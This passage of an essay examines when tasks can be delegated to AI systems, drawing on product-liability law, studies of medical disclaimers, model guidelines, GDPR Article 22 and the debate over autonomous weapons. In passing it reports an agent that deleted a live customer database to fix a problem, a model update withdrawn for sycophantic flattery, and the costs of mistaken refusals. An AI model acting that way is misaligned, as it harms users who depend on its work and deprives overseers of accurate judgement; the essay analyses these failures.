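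An agent should ask before doing something irreversible. Tomašev and colleagues give financial trades, deleted databases and emails to outsiders as examples of actions that are hard to undo. Asking takes seconds, whereas the deletion at PocketOS led to a 30-hour outage. But requests have to be rare and informative. A user who gets 200 a day and spends ten seconds on each will need over half an hour a day, and will probably soon approve them unread. She is more likely to stop if she is told that the agent is about to delete the live customer database, with no backup since March, than if she is only asked whether to proceed.

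Another weakness of confirmation is that the agent must recognise the dangerous step. The PocketOS agent treated deletion as a reasonable way to fix its problem.

### Safer design comes before warnings

Product law has long dealt with companies that could either make a product safer or warn people about it. In the United States, the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998) holds that a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design. Under this rule, a company that can reasonably design a risk out of its product must do so, even if a careful user who obeyed the warning would have been safe.

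The Texas Supreme Court followed this rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic was badly injured when a 16-inch tyre exploded as he tried to fit it to a 16.5-inch wheel. A prominent label on the tyre warned against doing this and showed a worker being thrown into the air. The court still upheld the verdict against the manufacturer, because a safer design for the tyre's inner edge was available. It accepted that people forget warnings, overlook them or don't take them seriously.

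The mechanic's mistake was plain and the label told him exactly what not to do, which gives some appeal to the older view that a seller could assume users would read and obey an adequate warning. But the safer tyre would have protected even careless users at a reasonable cost. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* relied on similar reasoning about Autopilot's manual.

Safer design for AI agents often means making their mistakes reversible or denying them access to dangerous tools. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, for example, works even if the agent misjudges the step and the user never reads a message. The medicines assistant could likewise have software that blocks any order for certain drugs until someone enters a recent kidney test result.

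But the rule requires only reasonable designs. Nobody can remove every wrong medical answer from a general-purpose chatbot without removing the right ones too, which would leave the woman with the swollen calf worse off. Some risk has to remain, and warnings are one of the few ways left to reduce it.

### Disclaimers are disappearing

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often models warned people who asked about their health. They asked models released from 2022 onwards each of 500 medical questions three times, and also gave them 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They counted a disclaimer only if the model said it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so a suggestion to see a doctor did not count.

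The share of answers to the written questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for the 2024 models and 0.97% for the 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 included none.

The trend is probably real, but the figures need some care. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers used the models through their programming interfaces, so they would have missed any standing notice in a company's app. Their figures for images are also hard to reconcile. They report that the overall disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, yet Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash added a disclaimer for 68.8% of chest X-rays and more than a quarter of the other images. A simple average of the four 2025 models would be about 10%.

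The disclaimers were never well matched to risk. GPT-3.5 Turbo attached one to 80.7% of its answers on mental health but to only 0.3% of those on drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can be fatal. With images, however, models warned more often about serious findings. More accurate models gave fewer disclaimers. This may be partly appropriate, but Sharma and colleagues consider it a safety concern because even an accurate model can mislead people who take its answer for a doctor's. They want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to the seriousness of the case.

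Warnings are more useful when a system attaches them only to the answers it is more likely to have got wrong than when it attaches them to every answer. Suppose 10 of a system's 100 answers are wrong. If all 100 carry the same disclaimer, it doesn't help the user decide which to check. If the system flags only 20 answers, and these include 8 of the wrong ones, the user can find those 8 errors by checking 20 answers instead of 100.

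### Do warnings change what people do?

Some experiments have tested whether disclaimers affect behaviour, which Sharma and colleagues did not. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people logic problems and estimation tasks. Participants answered alone, saw an AI model's advice and then answered again. Some saw the advice with a disclaimer, some saw it with the uncertain parts highlighted, and some saw advice that gave no direct answer. These measures reduced overreliance but generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. A warning may not help people if it makes them reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

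A warning may work better when it is worded in the first person. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, as in the paper's title, people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Even with the first-person wording, people still accepted some wrong answers.

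A specific expression of doubt can help a user, but not enough for a delegator to rely on it as the only safeguard. It also has to appear on the answers that are likely to be wrong, and a model that is confidently wrong will not add one.

### Does a warning shift responsibility to the user?

A warning sometimes shifts the risk of relying on an answer to the person who asked for it. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), an advertising agency asked a bank whether a client was creditworthy. The bank replied favourably but "without responsibility", the client failed, and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords held that the disclaimer protected the bank. A business that asks for a free opinion and receives it with such a disclaimer can fairly bear the risk of relying on it.

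English law is less willing to uphold disclaimers against people with little choice. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), the buyer of a modest house had relied on a report by a surveyor who carelessly missed a serious defect. The House of Lords held that it was unreasonable for the surveyor to rely on a disclaimer, partly because people buying such houses often could not afford a second survey. The patient with no doctor is much more like this buyer than like the advertising agency. By statute, a business also cannot use a notice to exclude liability for death or injury its negligence causes.

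A warning to the user is an even weaker defence against a claim by someone else. Munich Regional Court I (2026) considered this in a case about the AI-written overviews that Google shows above its search results. When people typed the name of a Munich publisher, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". In January 2026, anyone who accepted the suggestion could get an overview that began with "Yes", described dubious practices such as subscription traps, and gave advice on how to respond. The system had apparently confused the publisher and its subsidiary with other companies, and none of the pages it linked to connected them.

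Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. In its judgment of 28 May, the court accepted that this might be true but held that it was no defence. German courts already hold publishers liable for a false headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article corrects it. The overview was a complete answer, with no indication that it might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to check it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to verify every link.

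That last point applies to many AI products. A company that advertises a tool as a way to save time can't easily argue that a sensible user would have repeated the work.

Checking might not have helped much either. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the start-up Oumi, which found that the overviews were right 91% of the time but that the linked pages did not support 56% of the right answers, so a careful user would often have been unable to confirm even a true statement.

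*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) goes too far in concluding that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public now "owns what that system says". Days later, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a trademark case about AI overviews that recommended cheap imitations of branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) suggests that the Berlin and Munich decisions may be compatible, because the Berlin overviews largely repeated the search results while the Munich overview made claims of its own.

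The Munich ruling is also an interim injunction, which the claimants sought to stop Google from making the statements. Such an order does not depend on fault, so the court did not decide whether Google had been careless or owed damages (LG München I, 2026, official German text). Google was preparing an appeal in June (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

It is unclear whether a prominent warning would have changed the result. It would have removed one of the court's reasons, but the publishers would still have lost any customer who read the warning and believed the accusation. Bruce Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026) gives a harsher example, in which a Google summary falsely identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender. He is suing in Ontario, and a warning shown to readers could not count as his consent.

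A warning shifts responsibility to the user mainly when she bears the risk herself, understands the warning and has a realistic alternative. If any of these is missing, the company that wrote the warning keeps most of the responsibility.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic wants its model Claude to know the limits of its expertise and be honest about how confident it is. Anthropic also wants Claude generally to raise any concerns about a task before starting instead of giving up halfway. They add that pausing for human confirmation is usually most worthwhile just before a destructive action.

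They also worry about too much caution. The Decoder quotes one passage that contrasts real information with "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability", and another that says Claude should treat users as intelligent adults. Both passages favour giving the woman with the swollen calf a frank answer over referring her to a doctor she doesn't have.

OpenAI's equivalent, the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), separates misunderstanding a task from performing it badly, for example by giving the wrong dose of a medicine. Under the spec, the model should ask clarifying questions where appropriate to prevent misunderstandings, and should express uncertainty, control side effects and stay within bounds to limit the damage from poor performance. In August 2026 the company added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false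 premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

The first Model Spec, published in 2024, also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. On this ranking, a wrong answer with a warning is better than one without, but worse than no answer.

Both companies prefer warnings, questions and partial help to refusal when the problem is competence. Neither the constitution nor the October 2025 spec sets a confidence level below which a model must stop. A developer's models may also not behave as its guidelines describe. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra still guesses at many facts, despite OpenAI's advice about uncertainty.

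OpenAI's usage policy prohibits customers from using its models for tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* says that people can still ask the models such questions, and describes the policy update as essentially an attempt to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* likewise describes such terms as a way of shifting the burden to users.

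The policy is a poor guide to a model's competence. It depends on whether the law requires a licence to give the advice, so it would stay the same if a model became better than most doctors, and it permits tasks that the model does badly if they need no licence. A user with no access to a professional can follow the policy only by going without the advice.

### Agents that object

Apart from any doubt about its own ability, the system may have grounds to tell the delegator that the task is a bad one to delegate. Tomašev and colleagues want AI agents to do this, drawing on research into how people delegate to each other.

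In aviation, an "authority gradient" is a large difference in experience or rank that makes communication harder. A captain may wrongly assume that a junior co-pilot knows something, and she may be too intimidated to correct him. Similarly, a delegator may give an agent a task too difficult for it, and the agent may accept without question.

They also describe a "zone of indifference", the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. For present AI systems, they say, this zone covers almost anything that does not trigger a safety filter. The retailer's request might well fall within it, since choosing staff from a spreadsheet looks like ordinary office work. The danger grows when agents delegate to each other. If one agent passes the retailer's scores to a second for ranking, and a third writes letters to the bottom 40, each may do its own part properly while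 none checks whether the scores were suitable for this purpose.

Tomašev and colleagues propose "dynamic cognitive friction". An agent should recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough in context to justify challenging the delegator or asking a human to verify it.

They recommend steeper authority gradients for irreversible tasks, but they also say that steep gradients discourage objections. The best way to resolve this tension is to separate the power to decide from the freedom to object. The captain keeps command of the aircraft, but the co-pilot must speak up about the fuel. Likewise, an agent about to delete a database should have less authority to act on its own and more encouragement to raise problems.

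Training on human ratings often discourages a model from objecting to a task. Suppose a rater compares two replies to the retailer, one that starts work on the list and one that points out that the scores do not show who was on sick leave. The rater may well prefer the first, and will never meet the worker who wrongly loses her job. Over many comparisons like this, objecting earns lower ratings, and training makes the model sycophantic, meaning that it tends to please users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement.

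In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened other signals that kept sycophancy in check. Zvi records in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the company's guidelines already told models not to be sycophantic.

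A delegator can test whether an agent objects to unsuitable tasks before relying on it to do so. The retailer could mix ten plainly unsuitable jobs with ninety ordinary ones and count how often the agent objects to each kind. An agent that objects to everything is no more useful than one that never objects, because staff will learn to ignore it. Even if the agent does well on the test, the retailer still has a duty to think about what it delegates, since the agent has only the information the retailer gives it.

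### When each response is defensible

The right response depends on how severe and reversible the harm would be, who would bear it, how much the user knows and how reliably the system can detect its own limits.

| Response | Defensible when | Inadequate when |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | Mistakes are minor, easy to undo and fall on the user | The user needs to know which answers to doubt |
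| Warning about this task | The user bears the risk and can check the answer or go elsewhere | The harm falls on someone who never sees the warning |
| Request for confirmation | One step is serious or irreversible, and the user knows enough to judge it | Requests are so frequent that people approve them unread |
| Partial help | The system is reliable on part of the task, and the user has no better source | The user is likely to mistake the part for the whole |
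| Handing over | The stakes are high and a competent person can respond in time | Nobody is available, or the delay is itself dangerous |
| Refusal | The harm would be severe, and doing nothing or using another source is safer | The user has nothing better and the system's help would probably do more good than harm |

Reliable detection matters more for refusing than for warning, because a mistaken refusal stops work the system could have done, while a mistaken warning only adds a sentence. Suppose 30 of an agent's next 100 tasks will fail, and it refuses 40. If those 40 include 27 of the 30 failures, it gives up only 13 tasks it would have completed correctly. If it chooses no better than chance, it prevents about 12 failures and gives up about 28 successes. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were much closer to chance than to the first case.

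With a detector that poor, the deployer should not base the decision on the system's confidence. It can instead set fixed rules, such as sending every dismissal to a manager and delaying every deletion by 48 hours.

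## Are there tasks that should not be delegated however well the AI performs?

A rule that a manager must decide every dismissal makes sense while AI systems make these decisions badly. If a system came to make them better than any manager, that reason for the rule would disappear. Some people would keep the rule anyway, because they think a person ought to make certain decisions even if a machine would decide better.

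The claim that some tasks should not be delegated however well the AI performs is easy to confuse with doubts about performance. Suppose a family court must decide which parent a child will live with, and an AI system has proved better than judges at predicting where children thrive. Good test results could reassure someone who worries that the system might miss signs of abuse, but not someone who thinks that no parent should lose custody through a machine's decision, even a correct one. The law on non-delegable duties does not support this second objection, since it lets a hospital hand over the work and only keeps the hospital liable.

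### What Weizenbaum thought computers ought not to do

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made the best-known early case for such limits. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements back into questions. He was troubled by how readily people believed the program understood them. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he accepted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these might be correct, but he still thought nobody ought to give computers such tasks.

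*Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes Weizenbaum's main reasons for not delegating judgment to computers. He argued that even a correct decision by a computer would rest "on bases no human being should be willing to accept", and that nobody knew how to make a computer wise. He thought that people come to understand each other through having bodies, childhoods and relationships, which a computer lacks. He also feared the effect on how people see themselves. Berry's *The Limits of Computation* quotes his complaint that computers had reinforced an "ever more mechanistic image" of man. A society that lets machines judge may come to believe that judgment is just calculation.

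Weizenbaum's objection to giving computers tasks that demand wisdom is partly about competence. He wrote that people ought not to do so "now", so the objection would not apply to a wise computer. But Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes a stronger claim, that only humans should attempt some acts of thought, "however intelligent machines may be made to be". A critical review reproduced by the blogger akito-fujita (2023) objects that competent doctors and managers learn a tool's limits before using it. That is a fair reply to the worry about wisdom, but it does not address the stronger claim.

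### A decision by someone who can answer for it

One way to defend the stronger claim is to start from what the person affected is owed:

1. Some decisions, such as who will bring up a child, can change the course of a person's life.
2. Anyone subject to such a decision is owed a decision maker who can understand what it means to her, listen to her reasons and answer to her for the result.
3. A machine cannot do this, however accurate it is.

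It follows that letting a machine decide wrongs her, even if it decides correctly.

A mother who loses custody can ask the judge why her night shifts counted against her. An AI system could also give a fluent reply, so the argument against delegating the decision depends on whether the reply must come from someone who understands what it is to lose a child and could be ashamed of a bad answer.

The best objection is that the mother's right to an answer may harm other people. Suppose judges choose the wrong home for ten children in every hundred and the system does so for five. Insisting on a judge then puts five more children in every hundred in the wrong home, and those children have claims too. The mother could still get an answer from whoever chose and supervised the system. The argument for a human judge may justify giving up a little accuracy, but it is hard to believe it justifies giving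 up accuracy without limit. It is more convincing when the person who wants a human decision also bears the extra risk of error, because then she can choose for herself.

### Europe's right to a human decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a limited right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right applies whether or not the decision is correct.

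There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person affected, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if she explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for health data, which an insurer needs for most claims. To automate a decision based on such data, the insurer must have either her explicit consent or a legal basis that serves a substantial public interest. German law, for example, lets a health insurer automate a decision that grants the customer's claim.

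The word "solely" left an obvious way around the article. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender turned down a loan applicant, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision. The lender could not have explained the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

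In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores. The claims tool raises the same problem, because it is officially advisory but settles the matter in practice. The ruling does not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score, so it might not cover a bank that also considers income and savings.

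The court added to this protection in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of her credit score. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a mathematical formula alone would not be enough.

Lawmakers have been loosening limits on automated decisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most significant automated decisions, provided that people can contest them and obtain human intervention. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Under rules like these, a person's main protection is the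 ability to appeal to a human after an automated decision.

### Power that belongs to an office

Decisions by public officials raise a further objection, because an official's power is not hers to give away:

1. A legislature gives a public power to the holder of a particular office.
2. The power is legitimate only if that person, or someone she may lawfully appoint, exercises it and answers for it to the courts and to elected representatives.
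3. A machine holds no office and cannot answer to anyone.

An official who lets a machine decide therefore allows it to use a power that nobody gave it.

In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) explain why the second premise matters. Citizens can trust a bureaucracy because its officials answer, through their superiors, to elected politicians. This accountability depends on officials caring whether they lose their jobs or go to prison, and an AI system does not care about either.

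However, a legislature can authorise the machine. Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011 already allows a computer's decisions to count as those of a government agency. Schmitz and Bryson themselves think that AI can fit into a bureaucracy if human lines of accountability stay clear, staff can verify that the system works, and it does not weaken the bureaucracy's legitimacy or its ability to provide long-term stability. The argument therefore shows that an official needs permission to delegate, but not that nobody may ever give it.

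However, they also describe a danger that remains even when delegation is permitted. Civil servants have different moral outlooks, and some will question a cruel instruction or report it to the press. If a government replaced a thousand officials with one system that applied every instruction perfectly, it would lose that protection, so the danger grows as the system gets better at following instructions.

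### A letter that nobody decided to send

The Federal Court of Australia's decision in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows how a court may treat an official letter whose contents no official had considered. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million in tax and interest, and asked the tax office to cancel the interest, which was about A$335,000. An officer entered some details into a template, and the computer produced a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43, including interest. The officer did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich relied on it, borrowed money and paid that amount in full. The tax office later said that it had never decided about the interest, and in 2016 it cancelled only a small part of it.

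Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it outwardly. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority. The judges accepted that the letter naturally read as a promise and that the result might seem unfair, but they thought such mistakes would be rare.

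Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with technology, since automated systems were already making decisions without human thought. He would have asked whether the letter came from the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would regard it as a decision. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that the High Court refused permission for a further appeal.

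The software was a form-letter system, far simpler than AI, and the case did not decide whether officials may automate decisions. But it shows that requiring human thought does not always protect the citizen, because the majority's reasoning allowed the tax office to disown a letter on which Pintarich had relied. Kerr's approach would protect people better, because an agency would have to stand by what its system sent out until someone properly set it aside.

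Australian officials now try to settle the question in legislation. In its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), the Office of Parliamentary Counsel tells departments that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision, and that Senate committees will check whether the system would make discretionary decisions or apply fixed criteria to cases that need individual judgement. Australia still has no general statute, but Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) would create one in response to Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. Chaney says the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards.

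### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) make a different argument in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, which concerns weapons that choose their own targets:

1. Some acts, above all killing in war, ought to be done for the right reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for moral reasons.
3. So there is something wrong with letting a machine kill, even if it kills only those whom a good soldier would have killed.

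They compare the machine to a soldier who hates the enemy's ethnic group and enlists for the chance to kill its members. He obeys every rule of war, but most people would still be uneasy about sending him. Their other argument, that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules a machine could follow, is about competence.

There is a strong objection to this comparison. Unlike the hateful soldier, who has bad reasons, the machine has none. A guided missile has none either, and people judge its use by the reasons of whoever fired it. A commander who uses an autonomous weapon because it will spare more civilians has an excellent reason.

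A defender of the argument can reply that someone who fires a missile has usually chosen its target, while the commander may know nothing about the particular person whom the autonomous weapon kills. This is a better argument, but a different one. Its objection is that no human had a reason for killing that person, which would be true even if a machine could have reasons of its own. It also differs from the worry about a responsibility gap, since the commander may be fully to blame without ever having considered the victim.

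### Delegating the decision to kill

The main argument for having a person decide whether to kill is that nobody should be killed unless another person has considered whether it is necessary. A person can also show mercy that no rule requires, though human judgement does not make mercy likely. In the First World War, the poet Robert Graves saw a German soldier taking a bath and disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed his rifle to a sergeant, who shot the soldier.

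The main reply is that a more accurate machine could spare civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they need not protect themselves and do not act from fear or anger. If human crews wrongly killed ten civilians in every 1,000 strikes and a machine would kill four, insisting on human crews would mean six more civilian deaths for every 1,000 strikes. It would be hard to justify those deaths to the families on the grounds that a person should make the decision.

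This reply assumes that the number of strikes stays the same. If the machine made attacks so cheap that an army carried out 3,000 instead of 1,000, it would kill 12 civilians, two more than human crews would kill in 1,000 strikes. An army would also struggle to establish such error rates during a war. But these are reasons to doubt that the machine would save lives. If it clearly would, anyone who still insisted on a human decision would have to say how many additional deaths they would accept to keep it.

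The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human decision about each target, so a commander might satisfy it by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to switch a weapon on. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

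International rules on autonomous weapons remain unsettled. A UN conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference decides by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the states opposed. The US preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. The conference instead asked a group of experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The Swiss chair called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the failure and again called for rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

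After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said, more narrowly, that no major operation should begin "without a human being involved". An army could comply with the narrower version by having a general start a campaign and letting software choose every target.

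Bessent described the agreement to CNBC after returning from Shenzhen, but no written statement released after the talks recorded it. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. On AI, the written list from the leaders' previous summit, in September, provided only for a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). The South China Morning Post recalls a clearer understanding from 2024, which leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans but covers no other weapons.

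### What a signature is worth

Governments and companies often answer objections like these by having a person approve each decision. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that staff often spent about 20 seconds on each person a system called Lavender had marked as a target, mainly to check that he was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

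If the report is right, the approvals satisfied none of the three arguments. The officers learned almost nothing about the people they approved for killing, so they could not have explained why a particular man had to die. They held the office with the power to approve, but on the reasoning in *Pintarich* it is doubtful that they reached their own conclusion. Their only reason for approving a man was that the system had marked him.

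Such approvals can still have a legal effect. The UN's usual definition of an autonomous weapon covers systems that select and attack targets without human intervention, so a system that only recommends targets falls outside it, however quickly people approve its recommendations. The SCHUFA ruling dealt with a similar loophole for credit scores, but no treaty deals with this one.

European data protection authorities' 2018 guidance on Article 22 requires a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. Beyond these requirements, she needs evidence other than the system's own output, enough time to examine it, and the freedom to disagree without fear of punishment. She should also be able to give her own reasons for the decision, because a reviewer who can only cite the system's high score has left the decision to the system.

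Time is the hardest of these to provide. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each of 60 proposed targets finishes in 20 minutes. If the officer spends 20 minutes on each, the work takes 20 hours, so the army needs more officers or must attack fewer targets. Real judgement therefore removes much of the speed that made delegation attractive, and it brings back some human errors. A court that thinks parents are owed a judge's decision has to accept similar delays and errors, including placing some children less well than the machine would have.

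A ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, so its crew must use their judgement earlier, when they decide whether to switch on the automatic defences. Delegating the response is much easier to accept when the targets are missiles than when they are people, because people are owed an explanation for being targeted.
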